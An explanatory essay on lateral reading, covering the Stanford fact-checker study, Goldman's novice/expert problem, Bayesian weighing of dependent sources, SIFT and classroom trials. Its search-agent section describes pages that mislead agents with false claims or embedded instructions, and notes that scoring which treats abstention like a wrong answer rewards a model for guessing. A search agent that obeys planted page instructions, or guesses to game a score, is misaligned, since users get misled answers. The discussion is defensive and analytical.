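# Lateral reading for AI systems and the people who oversee them

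## Judging a page from inside and from outside

Lateral reading is a way of judging an unfamiliar source (the person, organisation or site that produced a text). The reader leaves the text and looks up what independent sources have published about its producer and its claims. In vertical reading, the reader stays on the page and judges it by its content, its design and what its producer says about itself. The name comes from Sam Wineburg's research group at Stanford University. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared how professional fact-checkers, historians and students judged live websites. Teachers then began to teach the method. It now has a second use, because language models search the web for people and somebody has to check what they find.

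*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes a hypothetical web page whose owner sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the owner keeps the promise, the flight costs £10 and the shopper should buy it. If the owner is lying, the shopper pays £100 and may not get a flight.

A vertical reader judges a company's website from the page itself, checking whether the layout is professional, whether there is a postal address, and whether the customer comments sound real. A lateral reader opens a new tab, searches for the company's name with the word "refund", and checks whether a consumer organisation or a newspaper has written about it. *What reading laterally means*, a chapter from a web-literacy textbook, gives two reasons for reading this way. The owner of an untrustworthy site will probably be untrustworthy about the site too, and even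 an honest owner has an incentive to describe the business flatteringly. The Digital Inquiry Group's *Teaching Lateral Reading*, a set of lessons from the organisation that succeeded the Stanford group, has students practise both ways of reading and compare them.

Two smaller habits go with lateral reading. Taking bearings means finding out who is behind an unfamiliar page before reading it closely, and click restraint means scanning a page of search results before choosing which one to open. A lateral reader also needs to consider where a claim started. A claim's primary source is the document or record that other pages take it from, and an echo is a copy or paraphrase that adds no evidence of its own. Sources are independent if they did not get the claim from one another or from the same origin. If forty travel blogs mention the 90% refund and all of them took it from the seller's press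 release, the shopper has found only one source, the press release, and the blogs are echoes of it.

### Whom to believe when you cannot check

The shopper cannot test the refund promise before paying, and so has to decide whom to believe about it. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, put the question in the form philosophers now discuss. A novice faces two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to trust one of the two more than the other.

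The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, since the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answered that one can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. A juror who did not see the crime can find out whether a witness was really there, and how good the witness's eyesight is. For experts, he listed five kinds of evidence:

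- the arguments that the two experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who are in a position to rate experts, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A vertical reader has little to go on besides the page's arguments. Goldman thinks arguments can give a novice some evidence of who knows more, such as when one expert rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any. But he warns that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than a real expert, and a well-written page can mislead in the same way.

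The other kinds of evidence are mostly found outside the page. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A reader who knows only the text of such a study is missing something important about it. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Even a novice can judge some of an expert's past answers, because many claims become checkable with time. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, today's shopper can't check the refund promise, but anyone who bought a ticket last week can.

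Much of lateral reading consists of looking up a source's record, which anyone with a browser can do, whereas Goldman conceded that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record.

### Putting numbers on it

How much should a professional layout count, and how much a bad report? Probability theory has a simple rule for this. Express the reader's opinion as odds, so that a 50% chance that the site is reliable becomes odds of 1 to 1. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio: the probability of finding that evidence if the site is reliable, divided by the probability of finding it if the site is unreliable. The rule is

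*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

where the prior odds are the reader's odds before the evidence and the posterior odds are those after it. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

Suppose that 88 in 100 reliable ticket sites have a professional layout, and so do 80 in 100 unreliable ones. The likelihood ratio of a professional layout is then 88/80, or 1.1. We can assume the same ratio for a postal address and for a page of happy customer comments, since a fraudster can supply these almost as easily as an honest trader. Now suppose a search finds a consumer organisation's report about buyers who never got their refunds. If such reports exist for 3 in 100 reliable sites and 30 in 100 unreliable ones, the likelihood ratio of the report is 3/30, or 0.1.

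| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the site is reliable | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Professional layout | 1.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| Postal address | 1.1 | 1.21 to 1 | 55% |
| Happy customer comments | 1.1 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| Damning outside report | 0.1 | 0.133 to 1 | 12% |

These figures are illustrative, but the imbalance is hard to remove. It would take twenty-five cues with a ratio of 1.1 to outweigh the one report. Even a search that finds no such report gives some evidence that a site is reliable. On the same assumptions, the search would find no report for 97 in 100 reliable sites and 70 in 100 unreliable ones. The resulting ratio of about 1.39 is slightly higher than that of the three on-page cues combined.

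The final figure is 12% whichever step comes first. The reason to take bearings first is that it saves effort, since a shopper who starts with the report can skip the page. Starting with the page also carries the risk that the shopper will stop at 57% and buy.

The layout, the address and the comments all come from the same owner, perhaps from the same template. Treating them as three separate pieces of evidence is generous, so 57% is if anything too high. Outside reports can also be fake. If a competitor may have written the complaint, its ratio moves back towards 1.

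### Eight reports or one report eight times

*Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) gives a formal treatment of partly reliable witnesses. It describes each witness by *p*, the probability that the witness reports something if it is true, and *q*, the probability that the witness reports it if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a report is *p/q* (the book's formulas use the inverse, *q/p*). Real witnesses fall between two extremes. At one extreme, the witness reports at random, so *p* equals *q*, the ratio is 1, and the report changes nothing. At the other, *q* is zero, so the witness never gives a false report and a single report settles the matter.

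If several independent witnesses report the same thing, their ratios multiply. Suppose eight ticket buyers each post online that their refund arrived. Some of the posts may be plants, so assume each is only twice as likely to appear if the seller is honest as if the seller is not. A shopper who starts from even odds multiplies by two eight times and reaches odds of 256 to 1, or more than 99%, that the seller is honest. If the eight posts are instead copies of one buyer's post, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%, even though the search results can look exactly the same.

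Bovens and Hartmann call witnesses independent when the chance of each report depends only on whether the reported fact is true, and not on what the other witnesses say or on any other fact. In their example of a murder, one witness says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. A detective should not be impressed by how well these reports fit together if the witnesses had a chance to confer, or if all of them saw only the jacket and guessed the rest.

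Goldman proved the corresponding point about experts. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let *H* be some claim, *X* the event that the guru believes it and *Y* the event that a follower does. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

*[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]*

where *P(X | H)* means the probability of *X* given that *H* is true. The left-hand bracket is the guru's own ratio. The right-hand bracket is what the follower adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether *H* is true or false, so both probabilities in that bracket are 1 and the follower adds a factor of 1, which is to say nothing.

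A follower who agrees with a random 80% of the guru's claims also contributes a factor of 0.8/0.8 = 1. Agreement counts as evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A follower who agrees with 80% of the guru's true claims and 40% of the false ones contributes a factor of 2, as much as one of the eight ticket buyers.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, retells the argument using the example of a weather forecaster. The people who repeat her forecast may know nothing about the weather but still be good judges of forecasters. If they picked her because her past forecasts came true, their agreement is a reason to believe her. This seems right, and it matters on the web, where a careful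 editor's decision to cite a page gives a reader more information than an automatic copy does.

But how much of Goldman's point does it overturn? An example in *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) helps answer this. Beth and Chad are sitting a logic exam, and Beth gets five answers in six right. If you see only Beth's answer, you should be about 83% confident in it (odds of 5 to 1). If Chad is equally good, works alone and gives the same answer, your confidence should rise to about 96% (25 to 1). If Chad always copies Beth, it should stay at 83%. If he copies her only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic, the effect depends on what you already know. If you didn't know how his assessment came out, his copying is evidence that she is good at logic, so you should trust her answer a little more. If you already knew, his copying adds nothing.

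So the evidence comes from the vetting, and a copy matters only as a sign that vetting took place. This is consistent with Coady's forecaster example, but the eight copies still don't count as additional evidence. It also suggests that eight followers who all consulted the same track record provide little more evidence than one.

Barnett also concludes that opinions can be dependent even when nobody has copied anyone. If a million people judge the sex of a chicken by the same fallible method, and never misapply it, their agreement is worth one opinion, even if they have never heard of each other. The test for dependence is whether one could have predicted the agreement. A lateral reader who finds the same figure on two sites should therefore ask how each site arrived at it, as well as whether one copied it from the other.

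All of this assumes that the reader can tell which sources are independent. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, denies that novices can. Scientists constantly rely on each other's work, and how much reliance is healthy varies by subfield, so only an expert can judge whether a consensus is suitably independent. People who reject climate science know this and accuse climate scientists of groupthink. They also cite dissenters with excellent credentials and say that the mainstream has financial interests of its own. Levy argues that novices have similar trouble applying each of Goldman's criteria. Even a mechanic's track record is limited evidence, because a driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. He concludes that people use these criteria only to extend the trust they already have to new people and new claims,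 so those who trust the wrong institutions will apply them just as diligently and reach different conclusions.

This objection matters little for the ticket page, because most shoppers already trust some consumer organisation or newspaper and only need to extend that trust to its verdict on an unknown company. The objection is much more serious in long-running disputes where each side has its own institutions. A reader who starts out trusting unreliable sources in such a dispute could read laterally for hours and become more confident in a mistaken belief.

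### How a search agent works

A search agent is a language model that writes queries, opens pages and decides when to stop and answer. Suppose a user asks one to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The model writes a query, and ordinary software sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. Each result has a title, an address and a snippet, which is a line or two from the page. The model picks a result, and the software fetches the page and adds its contents too. The model can then write another query, open another page, or stop and write an answer with citations, which are links to the pages the answer is based on. Many search agents are reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they plan their next search in those steps.

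This loop doesn't require the model to check who wrote a page. For the Lisbon query, the £100 ticket with the 90% refund is an excellent match, and a model that only compares prices will recommend it.

Schlichtkrull explains why it is difficult for a filter to catch such pages. If the owner writes that readers should ignore his competitors even when they are cheaper, the page contains an instruction, and developers can train models to recognise instructions hidden in web pages. But the refund promise is only a statement that may be false. True and false statements look much the same, and language models can produce truthful-sounding text on demand, so the agent has to find other evidence, as a person would.

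When the agent sees the list of snippets, it could practise click restraint by passing over an unknown seller in favour of a known one. After opening the page, it could take bearings by searching for information about the company instead of more flights. Before answering, it could trace the refund claim to its primary source and count any sites that merely repeat the claim as one source. It could easily miscount, because misleading documents from different sites often cluster, as Schlichtkrull notes, so a second opinion from the same list of results may be a copy of the first.

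His own proposal borrows its steps from automated fact-checking, a branch of language technology that imitates the work of professional fact-checkers. The agent would pick the claims worth checking, retrieve evidence about them, examine the sources of that evidence, decide what to believe, and explain the decision to the user. It picks claims first because every extra round of searching takes time and money. A few more queries are probably worthwhile before a £100 payment to a stranger, but they aren't for the name of Lisbon's airport. The agent also needs a policy for cases where it finds no evidence either way or the evidence conflicts.

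### The people who check the answer

An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's output. Some overseers are paid raters whose scores developers use to train the model. Others review a model's work before their employer acts on it. A user who must rely on a model's answer is also an overseer.

Overseers are in the position of Goldman's novice, except that they have to judge both the model and the sources it cites. The two jobs are easy to confuse. An overseer who clicks on the citation and finds the refund promise there has confirmed that the model reported the page correctly. As a check on the seller's honesty, though, this is still vertical reading, and the overseer knows no more than the first shopper did.

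Research on whether training helps people or models uses a few technical terms. Discernment is the gap between how far people trust true or reliable items and how far they trust false or unreliable ones. A lesson that makes students equally suspicious of everything does not improve it. An effect size, often reported as Hedges' *g*, is how far the trained group's average is above the untrained group's, in standard deviations. Reinforcement learning is training in which a person or a program scores a model's outputs and higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence found does not support an answer. Whether a model learns to abstain depends on the scoring. If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, a model scores higher on average by guessing that the ticket seller is honest than by admitting that it found no outside evidence.

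## What fact-checkers did that historians and students did not, 2016 to 2019

When Wineburg and McGrew published their study in 2017, American schools and colleges mostly taught students to judge websites with a checklist. The best known is the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). Meriam Library's *Evaluating Information* (2010), the handout for the test from California State University, Chico, lists 25 questions, including whether the links work, whether there is contact information, whether the address ends in .com, .edu or .org, and whether there are spelling mistakes. A student can answer almost all of them without leaving the page. An exception is whether the reader can verify any of the information in another source.

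The criteria are older than the web. In *A Short History of CRAAP* (2018), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist then at Washington State University Vancouver, traced them to 1978 meetings where a library network asked health care professionals how they judged health information, so that its librarians could choose materials by the same principles. When the web arrived, librarians applied the criteria to websites and then taught them to students. In 2004 Sarah Blakeslee of California State University rearranged them into a memorable acronym. The criteria probably worked well enough for choosing library materials, because librarians mostly choose among books that a publisher has already vetted, but a web page may have had no such vetting.

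There was early evidence that the approach did not work. Caulfield describes research from 1998 in which Ann Scholz-Crane asked students to evaluate two flawed websites. She gave only some of them a list of criteria, and told them they could use the whole web. One site carried an organisation's press release about its own research. Only 7 of 25 students noted that the organisation had produced the release, and the others took the contact person named at the bottom to be the author. Scholz-Crane found no sign that any student had looked outside the original document, whereas all four librarians who did the same exercise had. The students without the list were already using its criteria, so the list taught students nothing new.

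Checklists spread anyway. Tardiff (2022), in *Have a CCOW*, points out that they are easy to teach in a single library session. Ziv and Bene (2022), in *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age*, examined the advice 50 American universities gave students in 2019 and 2020 and found checklist advice at 48. More than half also recommended looking at other sites, usually without explaining when to do that and when to use the checklist. Only two consistently told students to check other sites first.

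### The study

Wineburg and McGrew (2016), in *Why Students Can’t Google Their Way to the Truth*, warned that growing up with the web does not make children good at checking what they find there. For the 2017 study, they wanted to observe people who should be good at it. They recruited ten historians with doctorates, who evaluate sources for a living, and ten fact-checkers from well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, who do the same work online. They also recruited 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford, which at the time rejected 95% of its applicants.

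Each participant sat at a laptop and thought aloud while browsing live websites, and the researchers recorded the screen. Before every task, the researchers reminded participants that they could open new tabs or go to other sites, so nobody had reason to think that leaving the page was cheating. The session had six tasks and took about 45 minutes. The working paper describes three of them in detail.

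In the first task, participants judged two web articles about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional body of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and had an estimated 200 to 500 members and one full-time employee. The College's article advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on any particular group of pupils. Participants had up to five minutes per site. They earned two points for a specific and correct description of a site, one for a vague description, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as that the two organisations were equally trustworthy.

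The second task used an article on minimumwage.com which argued that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and cost jobs in the United States. The site calls itself a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a non-profit research organisation. Both are products of Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, and neither site mentions the firm. After five minutes, the researchers told anyone who had not found the Institute that somebody else was paying for the site, and gave them three more minutes. Scores ran from 0, for judging the site by its surface features, to 4, for finding the firm behind it.

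The third task began with a printed news report about nine pupils who had successfully sued California over its teacher-tenure laws in *Vergara v. California*. Participants had five minutes online to find out who had paid the legal bill of more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded the organisation Students Matter. Participants who never named Welch scored 0. Those who named him from a single questionable site scored 1, and those who found his role in a reputable source and confirmed it in another scored 4.

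| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatricians: score on the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Paediatricians: score on the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Paediatricians: time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Minimum wage: score before the hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Minimum wage: time to find the Institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
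| Minimum wage: number who found the firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Lawsuit: score (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit: time to find Welch | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable than the College's. Five historians did not clearly prefer either site, and 60% of the students chose the College's. The average times for leaving the College's page exclude the two historians and nine students who never left it, so they understate the difference between these groups and the fact-checkers.

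On the lawsuit task, students were the fastest to find Welch, but they scored lower, partly because the rubric rewards good sources. Student 17 found the right name in 34 seconds but accepted it without comment from a partisan site that a teachers' federation had created. Because a correct answer can get a low score, the scores are a fair measure of how well people checked but don't show that the fact-checkers were right more often.

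### Two searches, click by click

Checker A, one of the fact-checkers, glanced at the minimum-wage article for six seconds and clicked on the site's "About" tab, where she learned of the Employment Policies Institute. She opened the Institute's site in a new tab, spent three seconds on its home page and went to its "About Us" page. "This is profoundly not helpful," she said of the description there. A little over half a minute into the task, she opened another tab and searched for the Institute's name.

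She skipped the first four results and chose the entry on SourceWatch, a reference site about lobbying and public relations. There she read that the Institute was one of several front groups that a PR firm had created. She scrolled down to a quotation from a *New York Times* reporter, who had visited the Institute and seen no evidence that it had an office. At 1 minute 27 seconds she clicked on the citation for the quotation, which led to a National Public Radio story. She used the browser's find command to jump to the Institute's name and check what the reporter had said, rather than reading the whole story. She returned to minimumwage.com only after reaching her verdict, just past the two-minute mark.

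Two of these steps were on pages that the suspect organisation had written about itself. Lateral readers use such pages to learn whom to look up. If we count evidence as the previous section did, SourceWatch and the radio story are one source for the missing office, because both rely on the same reporter's visit. It was a good source, since he had gone there to look. The fact-checkers typically went further, visiting six sites on average before reaching a conclusion.

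Historian K had the same idea as Checker A, and about a minute into the task she opened a new tab to look up minimumwage.com. But she typed "minimum wage.com", with a space, no quotation marks and no other search terms, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added "conservative?" and got another page of unhelpful results. She then went back to the article and clicked on the site's "Research" tab to see how legitimate its research looked, which was closer to her usual work. Wineburg and McGrew suggest that quotation marks and a phrase such as "who is behind" would have served her better.

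Historian N failed on the lawsuit for a different reason. He opened Wikipedia's article on the case, where Checker D found Welch's name, but went straight to its references to find the original court filing. He spent nearly three minutes on the filing, which never mentions Welch. It was the wrong primary source for a question about money, though historians are trained to look for primary sources and it would have been a sensible place to start a history of the case.

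### The separate skills

The groups differed most clearly in taking bearings. On the paediatricians task, every fact-checker looked into the organisation before judging its article, while about a quarter of the historians and almost none of the students did. Checker C left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for the College's name, and read on Wikipedia about the split over adoption. When he came back, he noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" in the article's abstract and recognised it as code for gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone, so looking into the College helped him understand the text as well as decide whether to trust it.

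The people who stayed on the page judged it with some care. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references, and several trusted it more because of them. This would be reasonable for an article in a scholarly journal. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* quotes Wineburg explaining that "overlapping safeguards" keep citation honest in academic publishing, and that an unfamiliar website has none of them. The College's list included real journals, but also two Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary. Students more often mentioned design. One liked the bullet points and the absence of banner advertisements, and another guessed from the .org address that a government agency might be subsidising the site. All of these features are easy to supply, so their likelihood ratios, as described in the previous section, are close to 1.

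Click restraint matters once the reader has left the page. Checker D spent nearly 20 seconds reading the search results for the lawsuit's funder before opening any. She skipped the first three because all were connected to Students Matter, and she also skipped the teachers' federation's site and an organisation she did not recognise. She then opened Wikipedia and three news articles in separate tabs. She found Welch's name on Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. The fact-checkers often scanned the whole first page of results, and sometimes the second and third, because they knew that website owners use tricks to push their pages up the rankings. This is why they were slower on the lawsuit.

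Lateral reading also takes skill in writing queries, as Historian K's search shows, and in handling the browser. In an interview on Pocket, Wineburg described watching smart people who did not know how to right-click to open a link in a new tab. They ended up with 11 overlapping windows, which makes it awkward to compare sources.

Finally, lateral readers need to know which outside sources to trust. The fact-checkers knew where various sites stood politically, and Checker A knew that non-profit status does not guarantee good intentions. But most of the students opened tabs with ease, and both they and the historians could easily tell the *New York Times* from the *National Enquirer*. Most of them lacked the impulse to leave the page. That is encouraging for teachers, since it should be easier to teach someone to leave a page than to teach them the reputation of every news site.

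### SIFT

Caulfield turned these habits into a routine. His 2017 textbook, *Web Literacy for Student Fact-Checkers*, taught "four moves and a habit", and according to *SIFT*, a page on the history of the method, it drew on the Stanford research. One of the moves, in the version that TeachThought's *The Difference Between Lateral Reading And Vertical Reading* reproduces, was to "read laterally". Caulfield (2019), in *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym*, revised the list and gave it a name, and a month later Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, explained each move:

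- Stop. Before reading or sharing a page, ask whether you know the source and its reputation. Later, if you find yourself lost in a maze of tabs, stop again and remember what you wanted to know.
- Investigate the source. Take about sixty seconds to find out who produced the page, what they know and what they want. A video about the benefits of milk means something different if the dairy industry made it.
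- Find better coverage. If you care about a claim more than about the page it came from, ignore the page. A reader who hears from a koala charity that koalas are extinct can simply look for the best report on the subject, or scan several to see what experts think.
- Trace claims, quotes and media back to the original context. See what a clip left out, or whether a research paper really contains the finding.

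Lateral reading is no longer a separate move in this version. Caulfield had come to see it as a principle behind at least two of the others. He combined the old habit "check your emotions" and the move "circle back" into "Stop", because both mean pausing. He also stopped telling students just to find the original, since the original may be worse than the copy. A newspaper's claim might come from a junk journal or an unsupported tweet.

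Two accounts of the Stanford study show why it is worth tracing claims to their source. Ziv and Bene say 64% of students preferred the College, and Overstreet (2021), in *Networked Reading*, says participants had 15 minutes for each site. The 2017 working paper gives 60% and five minutes. Neither difference affects the conclusion, but the original is the better source for the figures.

Caulfield expected people to ask whether SIFT was just another checklist. He replied that the CRAAP test is a long list of things to consider and rate, while SIFT is a short list of things to do, which puts less strain on the reader's attention. A more practical difference is that a website's owner can prepare for every question about spelling and contact details, but has much less control over what a search for the owner's name turns up.

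SIFT does take some of the fact-checkers' skills for granted. "Find better coverage" works only for a reader who can recognise better coverage. Caulfield thinks that students often have half-decent intuitions about this, which teachers can refine. That may be true of koalas and less true of the disputes that worried Levy, where people disagree about which institutions to trust. (Caulfield has since revised his advice for AI search.)

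### Would it work for everyone else?

McGrew and Wineburg (2019) call their work an expert/novice study in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, the journal version of the paper. Such studies can show what experts do, but not that a novice who copies them will do as well.

The study had only 45 participants, but luck is very unlikely to explain the result on the paediatricians task. All ten fact-checkers correctly described the College, while only three of the 25 students could tell the two organisations' positions apart. If 13 of these 35 people were going to succeed and their profession made no difference, the chance that all ten fact-checkers would be among the 13 is less than two in a million. Smaller differences, such as the one between historians and students on the lawsuit, could easily be noise. Wineburg told Poynter (2017) that the sample was suitable given how few full-time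 fact-checkers the country had, and that the study chose top performers to find principles others could learn.

A bigger sample would not remove the other differences between the groups, though. Fact-checkers judge online claims all day and could lose their jobs over a mistake. Stanford News (2017) quotes Wineburg as saying that "historians sleuth for a living", and the researchers had expected both historians and Stanford students to be experts. The education writer Stephen Downes found this absurd. He has a point, since most historians sleuth in archives of printed documents. But his objection mainly makes the historians' failure less surprising, and doesn't settle whether the fact-checkers' methods would help other people.

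The choice of sites also favoured lateral reading. Minimumwage.com conceals its backers, and the College's name and logo make it look like a mainstream medical body. A vertical reader is bound to struggle on such sites. Most professional-looking pages are presumably what they appear to be, so a vertical reader would often judge them correctly and save a minute. The Academy was the only clearly honest organisation that participants had to rate in these tasks. All the fact-checkers judged it correctly, but one honest site is too few to show how often lateral readers reject good sources. The suspect organisations were also well documented. Checker C's search led to a Wikipedia article citing the *Boston Globe* and civil-rights groups, and reporters had already exposed the Institute. A site that nobody has written about would be much harder to check.

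The fact-checkers may have known more to begin with. Eight of the ten worked in New York or Washington, the *New York Times* had written about Berman's front groups in 2014, and Wineburg and McGrew report no test of participants' prior knowledge. Such knowledge certainly helped some people. Historian H was one of two historians who quickly reached the right verdict on the College. He did so by following a link on the College's own site to Focus on the Family, which he knew was the evangelist James Dobson's organisation. In *Internet or Archive?*, McGrew compared the three groups on a contentious historical question, and both historians and fact-checkers found successful approaches.

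Still, the fact-checkers' behaviour suggests that most of them were learning about these organisations as they searched. Checker H wondered aloud whether the College was the main professional organisation or a splinter group. On the minimum-wage task, the group took an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds to identify Berman or his firm, a long time for people who already knew the answer. Their advantage probably came more from general knowledge of how front groups work and where to look them up than from knowing facts about these organisations.

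That kind of knowledge takes years to acquire, and Historian K's failed search shows that leaving a page is not enough without it. But Historian S, who also had no training as a fact-checker, left the College's site in under half a minute, searched for its name, and correctly concluded from a headline on the conservative news site Breitbart that the group was "heavily ideological". Two historians can't show how much an ordinary reader would gain from learning lateral reading, so researchers had to teach it to some students and compare them with others who had not had the lessons.

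## Classroom trials of lateral reading, 2018 to 2026

Wineburg's group at Stanford began turning the fact-checkers' habits into school lessons in 2018, with support from Google's charity, Google.org. The Stanford History Education Group's *Civic Online Reasoning* page describes "modest but promising gains" from a pilot in Northern California, followed by a full experiment in a Midwestern school district. In the pilot, six teachers gave six one-hour lessons to 441 students. Scores rose, but conversations with the teachers and the students' answers suggested that the lessons covered too many strategies. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues report in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022) that they therefore revised the lessons before the main trial to spend a larger share of the time on lateral reading.

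Other researchers soon ran their own trials. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) pooled 64 controlled experiments on lateral reading and three other ways of teaching people to judge sources.

### Inside a lesson

Wineburg and colleagues published the full plan for the third of their six lessons. Before this lesson, students have been introduced to lateral reading and tried it on minimumwage.com. The teacher asks how they would evaluate a web page if they had to stay on it, and collects suggestions such as checking the web address, the design, the advertisements and the date.

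The teacher then puts the Against Malaria Foundation's website on the screen and judges it aloud by these features. The address ends in .com, the design is plain, the text is mostly short bullet points, and red tabs ask for donations. A student might well become suspicious, but the teacher uses a question to show that the class has learned nothing about the people behind the site or their knowledge of malaria.

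The students then leave the site and look up the foundation themselves, working in groups. They should find that it is a respected British charity that supplies mosquito nets, that the charity evaluator GiveWell rates it as highly cost-effective, and that *The Atlantic* and Vox have profiled it.

The class repeats the exercise with a tweet from Joseph Mercola, and this time the source looks credible at first. Mercola is a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and the tweet gives a specific fact and links to an article. The groups should discover that he sells controversial dietary supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration warned him three times about illegal claims for his products. The teacher ends the lesson by asking who learned more, and why.

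Wineburg and colleagues call the teacher's part "demonstrating" instead of "modeling" because they don't want students to copy it. Their examples are well chosen, since a student who distrusted everything online would get the charity wrong and one who trusted credentials would get the doctor wrong. But using only examples where appearances mislead carries some risk, because students could conclude that a plain website is a good sign, when it is very weak evidence either way.

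Students also have to explain on the worksheet how they know the sources they found are trustworthy. This is probably the hardest question in the lesson. The plan's answers rely heavily on Wikipedia, which many of these students have heard teachers warn against.

### Government classes in Nebraska

The main trial took place in Lincoln, Nebraska, in a government course that the district requires. According to Lincoln Public Schools' *Stanford study is latest LPS effort to teach digital citizenship*, six high school teachers received the lesson plans. The researchers trained the teachers, who taught the six lessons over three months. Other classes had their usual government lessons.

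Students took a test before and after the lessons. In one task they had to explain why an article by eBay's chief executive about technology and small businesses might not be trustworthy. In others they had to judge an unknown person's photograph of the Syrian war, compare a government chart with an infographic that named no source, and choose between a well-referenced Wikipedia entry and a student essay on a college website. The task closest to the fact-checkers' work used a climate change website sponsored by fossil fuel companies. The second test had the same questions about different material.

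Edutopia's *What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy—and Students Should, Too* (2022) reports that, among 499 students, scores rose by 71% for those who had the lessons and by 25% for those who did not. These are gains over each group's own starting score, so they don't measure how many students succeeded. For example, a class that goes from 20 points out of 100 to 34 has improved by 70%.

The result is also smaller than it first looks when compared with the other classes. Wineburg wrote in The Conversation's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* (2025) that the students "nearly doubled" in ability compared to a control group. If both groups started at the same level, gains of 71% for the taught students and 25% for the control group would put the taught students about 37% ahead, which would still be a good result for six hours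 of teaching.

Accounts differ on how the classes were assigned to the two groups. The 2021 preprint by Wineburg and colleagues describes a matched design, in which researchers compare the taught classes with similar ones. The research group's web page on *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* calls the analysis "cluster-randomized", which would mean that whole classes were chosen at random to get the lessons. Matching is weaker evidence than random assignment, because teachers who take on a new curriculum may be more enthusiastic than those who don't. With so few teachers, a couple of very good ones could also noticeably affect the results under either design.

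### A nutrition course taught online

Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the counts missing from the reports on Lincoln. In the summer of 2020, they added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course at a large state university. Working in their own time, students watched videos about lateral reading, tried to evaluate a source, and then watched a recording of a researcher evaluating it. One source was an article from the American Council on Science and Health, which calls itself a "pro-science consumer advocacy organization" and takes money from companies with a stake in matters such as taxes on sugary drinks.

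Eighty-seven students took the tests before and after, and their average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. On one task, students had to decide whether a website that rejects the scientific consensus on climate change was a trustworthy source on global warming. The instructions said they could "open a new tab and do an Internet search if that helps."

Before the modules, only three students left the website, and two of them correctly questioned its credibility. Afterwards, 67 left, and 36 of them correctly questioned its credibility. The other 31 searched but then judged the site credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. Another 20 never left. The lessons therefore got most students to leave the site, but more than half of the class still failed the task.

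Many bad habits became less common. The number of students who thought a .org address made a site legitimate fell from 23 to 7, and the number who relied on the site's "About" page fell from 14 to 2. The test was about climate change rather than nutrition, so students had applied the method to a new subject.

There was no control group, so taking the test twice might explain some of the improvement. One version of the test was harder than the other, but half the students took them in each order, and both halves improved. The tests were voluntary, and the 87 students were the ones who completed everything, so they may have been more diligent than their classmates. Results from a trial that did have a control group suggest that these factors don't explain the rise from 3 students to 67.

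### A civics course with a comparison group

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, studied 230 first-year students at a public university in the northeastern United States that admits all applicants. Four instructors each taught at least one section of a civics course with lateral reading lessons and at least one without. The sections with the lessons had 136 students and the others had 94. Using the same instructors for both reduces the concern that more enthusiastic teachers caused any gains, though the instructors knew which sections received the lessons.

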